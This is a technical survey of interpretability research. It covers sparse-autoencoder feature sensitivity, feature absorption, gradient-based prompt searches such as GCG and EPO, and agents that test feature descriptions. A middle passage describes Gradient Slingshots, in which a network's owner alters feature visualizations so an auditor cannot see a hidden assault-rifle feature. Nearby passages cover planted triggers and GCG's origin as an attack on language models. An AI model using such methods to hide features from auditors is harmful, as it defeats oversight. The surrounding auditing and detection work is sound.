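One example feature activates on the word "resource". The snippets include a line of C code, a question about JavaScript's "resource" folder and a remark that a check isn't very "resource intensive". The new texts include a question about the resource directory of a Python application and a warning about heavy computation during resource allocation. If eight of ten such texts activated the feature, its sensitivity would be 0.8.

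In tests that start from a description, the same fraction is called precision, but a low value can result from a poor description. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt alongside the examples, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, though they don't report by how much. After reading some of the texts, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. With the "belt" feature, for example, a generator given 15 uses of "under someone's belt" will probably repeat the expression, but the description might lead it to write about clothes.

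### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

The main analysis used a *Gemma Scope* SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that met two conditions, explained below. Most of these had high sensitivity. The descriptions of 1,347 of them predicted their activations well, with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. But 82 of these 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

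Only 82 of the 1,347 features (6%) scored 0.5 or less, and only 23 (1.7%) scored 0.2 or less. With ten texts per feature, each score is a rough estimate. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.8 and the texts were independent, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance, but practically none would score 0.2 or less. The 23 lowest scores are therefore much better evidence of low sensitivity than the 82 as a group.

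Eight interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, this may be because the new texts began with the word meant to activate the feature, which left the model no earlier context. In general, failures were more common when that word came early in the text.

The generated texts may also have failed because the generator didn't capture what the examples had in common. To check this, people compared 102 texts with snippets that activate the feature, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the snippets and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating texts as indistinguishable. All 16 texts written for a different feature got one of the two lowest ratings, so the raters could tell when a text didn't fit.

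The generator was therefore probably not the main cause of the failures. But people may overlook the pattern that matters. For example, the GPT-2 XL neuron activated on days of the week only after the word "on", but a reader could easily accept "Monday was quiet" as another sentence of the same kind. Low sensitivity would mean that such a feature is narrower than it looks rather than unreliable.

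### Wider SAEs and the features left out

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for *Gemma Scope* SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. At a given width, SAEs with more features active at once had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features activate. The decline with width also appeared in seven types of smaller SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

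These averages cover only the features that met two conditions. First, a feature had to have at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. Second, at least 90% of its snippets had to activate it again after being cut out of the longer text. This second condition makes it less likely that a new text failed only because it was short, but it favours simple features that don't need much context. It excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. The decline with width also held at other cut-offs.

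An appendix table lists the average sensitivity of the smaller SAEs as 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 afterwards, which suggests that the second condition had a large effect. However, the figures after filtering are nearly the same for every SAE, so they may instead be the share of snippets that still activate the feature, which the condition forces to be high.

The exclusions matter for designing inputs because, for most features in the widest SAEs, even an exact copy of about 20 tokens from a real activating text did not reliably activate the feature.

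### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one reason a feature can be inactive on texts that seem to fit it. They call it feature absorption, and it happens when one property always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, s and h. Its activations are then s + h on "short" and s on other words that start with S. An SAE with one feature per property needs both features on "short". The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of each feature's activation times the length of its direction, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. But the SAE can instead give the "short" feature the direction s + h, of length about 1.41. That feature alone then reconstructs the activations on "short" perfectly, so the "starts with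 S" feature stays inactive there and the sum falls to about 1.41.

For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short". Encoder weights of s − h give 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training therefore favours a feature with an exception that nobody would guess from its top examples.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small SAE trained on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the pattern when one feature occurred only together with another.

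In a *Gemma Scope* SAE, a feature for words starting with S was inactive on "short", while a feature for the word "short" was active. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the model's "starts with S" direction as the S feature's was. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. Setting it to zero also affected the model's ability to name that letter far more than removing any other feature did.

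Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider SAEs and those with fewer active features. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same conditions, but it is unknown how much of this absorption causes. *SAEBench* (2025) illustrates absorption with a "starts with S" feature that activates on 95% of S-words and misses an arbitrary 5%. A gap that small would hardly lower sensitivity. A sensitivity score of 0.2 would require either many other features to absorb parts of the same one or a different cause.

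### Added adjectives and paraphrases

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the noun's original features, and more adjectives deactivated more of them. The results were similar for Matryoshka SAEs, a type designed to reduce absorption, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the loss. Some of the lost features may be working correctly, because they may respond to a noun that directly follows "a", a pattern the adjective removes.

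Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested features' sensitivity, meaning how reliably they stay active when a language model paraphrases a text. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497. Making the SAE four times as wide hardly changed their sensitivity. By contrast, Tian and colleagues had found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs and higher sensitivity when more features were active.

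The two studies differ too much for either to refute the other. The GPT-2 SAEs had at most 12,288 features, far fewer than the *Gemma Scope* ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations into one vector before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at individual tokens. A paraphrase can also remove the word a feature responds to, while texts generated from 15 examples should keep it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does at least confirm that the number of active features matters. In artificial data with known features, this number controls a trade-off between how many of the right inputs a feature detects and how many wrong ones it activates on.

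In the paraphrase study, weak activations were the most likely to disappear. Paraphrasing removed 94% of the eighth of activations closest to the cut-off, but only 0.6% of the eighth farthest above it. In a *Gemma Scope* SAE, it removed 62% of the tenth closest to the feature's threshold and 1.5% of the tenth farthest from it. An input that activates a feature well above its threshold is therefore much more likely to still activate it after rewording.

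Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to train more reliable SAEs. They added a penalty for when a feature is active on a text but, on a paraphrase of that text, doesn't score clearly higher than the features just below the cut-off. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rarer features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The improvement was smaller in a Qwen model, and there was none in Gemma 2 9B.

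*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets absorption by penalizing the spread of one concept over several features with similar directions. The penalty reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less well. Jin and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, and reducing absorption may not improve it, since Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also declines with width in Matryoshka SAEs.

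### The limits of an accurate description

If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.2, a text written from an accurate description will activate it only about one time in five. A better description helps only if it includes the exceptions, as in "words that start with S, except 'short'". Those exceptions can look arbitrary, and a designer would have to run many texts through the model to find them.

Activating the feature is easier with several texts than with one. If each text has a 20% chance of activating it (a sensitivity of 0.2), the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The designer still has to measure the activations to know which texts worked.

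Low sensitivity also affects how to interpret the description tests in earlier sections. Suppose only 40% of the texts written from a description activate the feature. If 90% of the texts generated from examples activate it, the problem is probably the description or how the generator interpreted it. If only about 40% of the texts generated from examples activate it too, the description may be as good as a short one can be, and rewriting it is unlikely to help much.

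## Searching for activating text with gradients

A gradient search starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step to raise the feature's activation. Unlike the methods described so far, it doesn't need a description, a list of words or a set of examples. The resulting input may contradict what researchers believed about the feature. The method comes from work on images, where small changes are easier to make than in text.

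### Feature visualization

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, began with an image of random noise and adjusted all of its pixels at every step:

new x = x + η∇f(x)

Here f(x) is the feature's activation on the image x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η is a small step size. If the gradient is 3 for one pixel and −2 for another, and η is 0.01, the program raises the first pixel by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.02.

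With no other constraint, the search ends with an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The feature responds strongly to it, but people can't interpret it. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the search maximises

f(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) measures how unnatural the image is and λ sets how much that counts. For example, R(x) can be the total difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Olah and colleagues describe two alternatives. The program can shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes. Or it can search only among images that a generative model is able to produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts reflect the feature and which come from the generator.

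The main argument for searching is that it separates what activates a feature from what merely occurs alongside it in photographs. But a single generated picture can still be misleading. For one neuron, the search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When researchers generated several pictures at once and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

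### Manipulated pictures and planted triggers

A more serious objection is that someone who controls the network can choose what the picture shows. The search starts from noise and passes through images that don't look like photographs. The network's owner can therefore retrain it so that, on these images only, the gradient leads towards a picture they choose, while the feature's activations on real photographs hardly change.

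Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, altered a weapon detector built on CLIP to hide its assault rifle feature from an auditor. They had mislabelled the detector's training images so that it classified assault rifles as harmless. Searching for an image that activated the feature produced a recognisable rifle before the manipulation and something like a gentoo penguin afterwards. The feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector's accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%. In an ImageNet classifier, making the search result for "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

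The top dataset examples exposed the manipulation, because none of the 100 test images that most activated the rifle feature showed a gentoo penguin. The attack also requires control over the network's weights, so it matters mainly to outside auditors. Researchers studying a network that nobody has tampered with must instead determine whether the pictures tell them anything useful.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 triggers in an image classifier. One trigger was a fork, which made the network more likely to predict "cicada". They then generated pictures with nine methods and asked 1,000 people to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives two figures for feature visualization because the team tried two ways of representing the image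 during the search.

| Pictures shown | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization of inner neurons | 12% and 24% |
| Feature visualization of the target class's output neuron | 12% and 37% |
| Best single method, patches made with an image generator | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 49% |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. With the better version of feature visualization for the output neuron, 97% of people identified a smiley emoji, but nobody identified a wood-grain style applied to the whole image.

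The team chose the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the target class. Pictures of these neurons did no better than pictures of the output neuron with one representation, and clearly worse with the other. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of individual neurons include much that is unrelated to the trigger. An input that strongly activates one inner neuron may therefore be a poor guide to what produces a target output. The planted associations were also unusually strong, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find.

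### Swapping tokens

Text is harder to search than images because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. A language model converts each token into a vector, and a program can easily compute how to adjust that vector to increase the feature's activation, but the adjusted vector will almost never match a real token. According to *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024), replacing it with the nearest real token can leave the feature with a low activation. Trying every text is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. Even replacing just one token in a given 12-token prompt allows 600,000 possibilities.

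The usual solution is to use the gradient to find promising replacements and then test some of them. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appeared in 2023 as a way to attack language models.

To get a gradient for tokens, the program writes each one as a "one-hot" list, with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding matrix gives the token's vector. The calculation is now an ordinary multiplication, so a single backward pass through the model gives a gradient for every entry in the list, including the zeros. These gradients estimate the effect of every possible replacement:

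estimated change = (v − u)·g

Here u is the current token's vector, v is the replacement token's vector, and g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the vector at that position.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the feature's activation is their product. The current token's vector is (1, 0.5), so the activation is 0.5 and the gradient g is (0.5, 1).

| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change | Real change |
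|---|---|---|---|
| example | (2, 2) | +2.0 | +3.5 |
| seven | (−1, 3) | +1.5 | −3.5 |
| river | (4, 0) | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| case | (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The estimates are accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. "Seven" has a promising estimate but makes the result much worse. If the program tests only the three tokens with the highest estimates, it finds the best replacement, "example", but never tries "case", which would also have helped.

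The full search repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradient for every token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the highest estimates, for example the top 512.
3. Make a few dozen new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist for its position.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the highest activation.

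When a feature's activation is exactly zero, small changes leave it at zero, so the gradient can't guide the search. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, avoided this problem by maximising the product of the model's activations with the SAE feature's decoder direction, which can rise even while the feature is inactive. This product isn't the feature's activation, however, so a high-scoring prompt still has to go through the SAE's encoder to confirm that it activates the feature.

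### Trading activation against fluency

The prompts that GCG finds are usually gibberish, made of word fragments, punctuation and several languages. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unlikely text, which has the same purpose as the image penalty R(x). Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ · CE(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation on the prompt t and CE(t) is its average cross-entropy:

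CE(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it, and n is the number of tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the cross-entropy would be log 40, or about 3.7, which is also the average for 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of text. The standard deviation is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues consider a prompt's cross-entropy normal if it is below about 6.

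The best prompt depends on λ. The table below shows this with two prompts from the team's experiments on one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. The last three columns give L for different values of λ.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 5.60 | 3.86 |
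| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 6.29 | 2.45 |

The strange prompt scores better at the two lower values of λ because its activation is higher, while the ordinary prompt scores better at λ = 1. Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.66.

No single value of λ suits every feature, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. It makes 32 variations of each prompt by swapping tokens, then picks the best of all the variations for each λ. The researcher gets a range of prompts from fluent to strange. Every 30 rounds, EPO deletes all but one prompt and continues from there, because the search often gets stuck where no single swap helps. This can happen when a word consists of two tokens, since changing either one alone produces nonsense.

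The neuron in the table responds to phrases that introduce examples. Prompts found with EPO show that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", and that combinations such as "ie for example" activate it strongly. A dataset search would be unlikely to find such rare combinations. Among prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's best activations were 1 to 1.5 units higher than the highest from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

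These prompts show only part of what the neuron does. Many unrelated texts produced activations of up to 5, and the neuron responded mainly to example phrases only above that level. The results also depended heavily on luck. Across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single failed run is weak evidence that no suitable text exists.

EPO's advantage over searching a dataset also shrinks when the text has to be fluent. Thompson and colleagues tried to align the model's internal state with 350 random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens when cross-entropy was not limited, but slightly worse when the limit was 6.

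Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to SAE features in GPT-2 Small and an early Gemma model. Most of the resulting prompts resembled the features' top dataset examples. For one feature, the team expected text about something being prohibited, but the prompts were mostly about meetings. The researchers concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong.

### Search compared with prompts written from descriptions

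In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared ways of activating 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked GPT-4o to write prompts that would strongly activate each feature, and gave it the feature's Neuronpedia description and top examples, which EPO did not receive.

Two variants of EPO aim to make its prompts more natural. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the current prompts, and the search continues from the new versions. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random ones, and another language model fills in the rest. Both variants can change several tokens at once, which helps when the search gets stuck changing one token at a time.

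The table shows the percentage of features on which each method produced a higher activation than the method it was compared with. The comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Method | Beats GPT-4o | Beats top dataset examples | Beats standard EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.9% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% | 60.0% |
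| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | 17.3% | 2.7% |

These results cover fewer features than the benchmark contains. According to the paper's appendix, they come from 102 Gemma features, and GPT-4o wrote a prompt in the permitted range for only 75 of them. The 97.3% therefore appears to be 73 of those 75 features. More than half of GPT-4o's 612 prompts fell outside the range, presumably because most of them were too predictable.

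Excluding those prompts doesn't explain the gap. The appendix also reports each text's activation ratio, which is its activation divided by that of the strongest dataset example. With all prompts included, the average ratio was 3.33 for EPO and 0.68 for GPT-4o. Some of these ratios must be wrong, because one dataset example has a ratio of 35, and by definition no dataset example can exceed 1. The win percentages are more reliable, since they compare texts for the same feature and don't depend on the divisor.

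A bigger difference between the methods is the number of attempts. GPT-4o wrote about six prompts per feature and got no feedback on how strongly they activated it, while EPO tested thousands. The comparison shows that the search finds much stronger inputs, but it doesn't separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of measuring the activation after every attempt.

In some cases the description was clearly misleading. One feature activates mostly on the number "1", but Neuronpedia's description suggested something else. GPT-4o followed the description and wrote prompts that activated the feature only weakly, while the EPO methods found texts that activated it strongly. For another feature, the top examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations by naming famous people from the past. A researcher could use such prompts to correct the description.

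Graham and colleagues also used EPO to change a model's output by rewriting one sentence of a short story to make a different next word more likely. One story is about a politician's new healthcare plan, and ends with economists finding it either "sound" or "rash". To make "rash" more likely, EPO produced a barely grammatical sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache. This raised the probability of "rash", but apparently because the sentence suggested a skin rash, not a hasty plan.

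Such shortcuts were common. EPO inserted the target word in eight of 20 sampled stories. GPT-4o, which knew the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories, so a search is a poor choice when the task only requires understanding ordinary language.

In further tests, researchers tried to recover triggers planted in a model. Searching for prompts that produced particular output words rarely worked, but searching for prompts that activated an internal direction they had trained to detect the trigger worked far better.

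In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) also searched for prompts using an internal direction, then measured the effect on the output. They wanted to make models less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's incorrect opinion. They computed the difference between a model's average activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples, then used EPO to find eight-token prompts that moved its activations in the non-sycophantic direction. They report a sycophancy rate of 49.90% with these prompts, compared with 79.24%.

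This is good evidence that a search guided by an internal direction can find prompts that change behaviour. As with the edited photographs, showing that the direction caused the change would require a further test that holds the model's position along that direction fixed.

### Better starting points

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) investigated why token-swap searches so often get stuck. They first checked how useful the gradient estimates are. For 50 SAE features, they took prompts from earlier GCG runs, generated new replacements from the shortlist and recorded which raised the activation. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Many other helpful tokens had poor estimates, like "case" in the example above.

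The starting prompt mattered too. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the dataset maximum.

Their own method, ADAPT, therefore begins with a beam search that needs no gradients. It starts from single tokens, extends each one with tokens that the model considers likely, keeps the prompts with the highest activation and repeats. It sometimes inserts a token in the middle instead of adding one to the end. The team measured the activation at the last token, so if a feature responded only to "foo", a search that could only add to the end might produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before the final "foo".

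After this stage, ADAPT swaps tokens, taking about half of the replacements from the gradient shortlist and half from the model's own predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't replace all the others.

The team compared four methods on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One of them, BEAST, uses only a beam search.

| Method | Beats GCG | Beats BEAST | Beats EPO |
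|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |

GCG did better in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which may be why a combination of the two worked well throughout.

Whether GCG or EPO looks better depends largely on whether strange text is allowed. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of features in *ContextBench*, which counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 and so excluded most of GCG's prompts. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations instead, and GCG won. They also ran GCG on six independent prompts and took the best result, whereas EPO's six prompts tend to become variations of one another.

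A search can also target two features at once. Simply adding their activations could reward a prompt that activates only one of them. Both Shabalin and colleagues and Cardoso and colleagues instead used a formula that favours balance:

score = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, while 5 and 5 give 5,120. With this formula, ADAPT combined a feature for Marvel films with one for magnets and produced a prompt containing the words "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Some pairs don't work, because the two features may require different words at the same position. Shabalin and colleagues could activate a feature for legalisation and one for Wonder Woman on the same token only by making the fluency penalty very small, and they couldn't do it by hand in a few minutes of trying.

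### Whether the text needs to be fluent

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are harder to detect, more revealing about how a model works, and more likely to occur when people use it. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty makes prompts more revealing, and tested the claim in two ways.

They first ran GCG with λ from 0.3 to 9 to check whether the penalty helps the search avoid getting stuck. Higher values led to lower activations.

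They then asked three people, one of them an author, to rate prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). Adding a penalty with λ = 1 to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Prompts with higher activations got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG. ADAPT's prompts got the best ratings.

These results are good evidence against simply adding a fluency penalty to GCG, but they don't show that fluency is useless. The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top examples before judging the prompts, so they only had to recognise a known pattern. A string of fragments containing "exmaple" is easy to interpret for someone who already knows that the neuron responds to examples. ADAPT also builds its first prompts from likely tokens, takes half its swaps from the model's predictions and applies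 a fluency penalty late in the search, so its prompts may be easier to interpret partly because they are more fluent.

*ContextBench* doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't test whether more fluent prompts gave readers a better understanding of the features. It does support using cross-entropy to measure fluency. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94). But Graham and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and generic sentences can also lower cross-entropy.

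How fluent a prompt needs to be depends on its purpose. To find which words activate a feature, a researcher can search with little or no fluency penalty and look for what the strongest prompts have in common. Testing whether ordinary text could activate the feature requires a natural prompt, because a high activation on gibberish doesn't show that it could.

Starting from natural text may also be better than penalising unnatural text later. Saini and colleagues found that their most effective prompts were often fragmentary, multilingual or incoherent. When they started the search from an ordinary phrase such as "Please answer honestly", the prompts became more fluent without losing much of their effect.

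A researcher can also rewrite a strange prompt after the search finds it, as EPO-Assist does, and measure the activation again. If the feature stays active, the researcher has an ordinary sentence that activates it. If it doesn't, the rewriting removed something the activation depended on, and restoring the original tokens one at a time can show what it was.

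## Correcting descriptions with activation feedback

A gradient search finds texts that activate a feature strongly, but someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. When a text written from a description fails to activate the feature, that is evidence against the description. In the tests covered earlier, such failures only lowered the description's score. Since 2025, several teams have used them to revise the description, either by showing the activations to an AI agent or by training a model on them.

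### An agent that tests its own descriptions

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had the language model GPT-5 describe SAE features by running experiments on them. Their system, also called SAGE, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top dataset examples and proposes four descriptions. At least one has to predict what will not activate the feature.
2. It writes a test text for each description, and the system measures the feature's activation on it.
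3. GPT-5 compares the result with the prediction. It can accept the description, reject it or refine it, or it can keep the description and try a different text.
4. After several turns, it combines the accepted descriptions into a final one. A polysemantic feature can keep more than one.

For example, Neuronpedia described a feature in the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", which both gave zero activation, and narrowed its final description to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. It activated on the relevant commands in Python, C++ and Java, but not on "He turned the lock on the door".

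To compare descriptions, Han and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from each one. They call the success rate generative accuracy:

generative accuracy = (sentences that exceed half the feature's maximum) / (all sentences)

The maximum is the highest activation among the top ten examples. This measure is stricter than the precision Huang and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 XL neurons, because they counted any activation above zero.

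They also measured predictive accuracy, which tests predictions of the feature's activations on held-out text, as OpenAI's original score does. The table averages both measures over four layers of each model, with ten features per layer. GPT-5 wrote the Neuronpedia descriptions too, so the difference comes from the experiments.

| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
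|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less. A likely reason is that held-out text contains few counterexamples to the descriptions. If a feature activates on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", the description "contractions with n't" is still good enough to find the active word in a passage that contains "can't". But a model that writes ten sentences from that description will probably use "won't" and "don't" in several of them.

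### Trying every word in the vocabulary

SAGE starts from dataset examples, so it may miss triggers that don't appear in them. It also ignores how the feature affects the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that addresses both problems. It writes separate descriptions of what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests each description and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds.

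DAFI can put every ordinary token in the vocabulary into a short template and measure the activation each time, instead of relying on dataset examples. For Gemma 2 2B, this requires 255,994 very short texts. The table shows this search for one feature in layer 18.

| Text | Tokens tried | Tokens that activated the feature | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
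| "Despite" and the token | 50,000 at random | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" and the token | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

"Despite soundness" gave the highest activation, 9.75, while "Despite flawless" gave 9.06 and "Despite reassurance" gave 6.75. The three favourable words had not activated the feature on their own, so it needs the context. This suggests that the feature responds when "despite" introduces something good. Most of the dead features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues revived had activated on a single token after the start marker, but such a prompt would not have activated this one.

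DAFI uses two sets of texts to test a description of the inputs that activate a feature. One set matches the description, and the other contains near misses, which are texts on a closely related subject that the description excludes. Coverage is the share of matching texts that activate the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that don't. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two. The final description of the "Despite" feature scored 1.0 on both coverage and boundary rejection.

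A description can score perfectly and still be incomplete, as another feature in the same layer shows. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for it mostly involved the English word "the". DAFI's scan found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of those examples, including "InThe" (40.25) and the Italian words "Nei" (21.75) and "Nella" (17.75), which mean "in the". The description "Italian prepositional articles" then scored 1.0 for both coverage and rejection, even though it omits "InThe", which activated the feature far more strongly than the Italian words.

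On the output side, the agent amplifies the feature in a text that already activates it and records which tokens' logits rise and fall. Suppose the logit of "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so its output score is 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same 5 points but loses 1 point because it also covers "fierce", so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. This penalty discourages descriptions broad enough to fit anything.

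Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on the input side and, on the output side, with Token Change, their name for the clamping method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Because of the cost, they ran it on only 25 features, compared with 100 for the other methods.

| Method | Input score | Output score | Tokens used per feature |
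|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3% | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | – | 27.8% | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.08 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.30 million |
| DAFI | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

The comparison gives DAFI two advantages. Its agent receives these scores while it works and keeps the round with the best results, so a lucky set of test texts can raise the final figure. SAGE did not have these scores as a target. DAFI also writes its output descriptions from the same list of changed tokens that it uses to score them, whereas Token Change was designed around clamping on random passages. Liu and colleagues had a second language model repeat the judgements, and it agreed on 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions about output descriptions. The results therefore probably don't depend on one lenient judge, but this check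 doesn't remove either advantage.

The vocabulary scan is most useful for studying a few features. It processes 87% fewer tokens than the dataset scan behind Neuronpedia's examples for one feature, but 86% more for 100 features, because some features need further scans of their own. Starting from the vocabulary scan also led to a slightly lower input score (88.5%) than starting from dataset examples (91.4%).

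### An image agent and a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of most SAE features, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has found it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) avoids this problem by testing its agent, SAIA, on 130 image recognisers built to rely on known attributes. For example, one gave birds higher scores when they were on a beach. SAIA studies a whole recogniser rather than a single feature. It generates and edits images to find the attribute, then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the suspected attribute. If the recogniser's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA tries again.

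In one case, SAIA first concluded that a teddy-bear recogniser gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. Among the new images, those of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its conclusion.

The most relevant tests used ten extra recognisers, each with two planted attributes. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when a recogniser needed both, but in only 20% when either one was enough. MAIA, an earlier agent that doesn't check its conclusions, never found both. A recogniser that needs only one of the attributes resembles a polysemantic feature, where a description can pass a test even though it leaves out a meaning. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops too early because it has already found one attribute that works.

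### Training a model to write better descriptions

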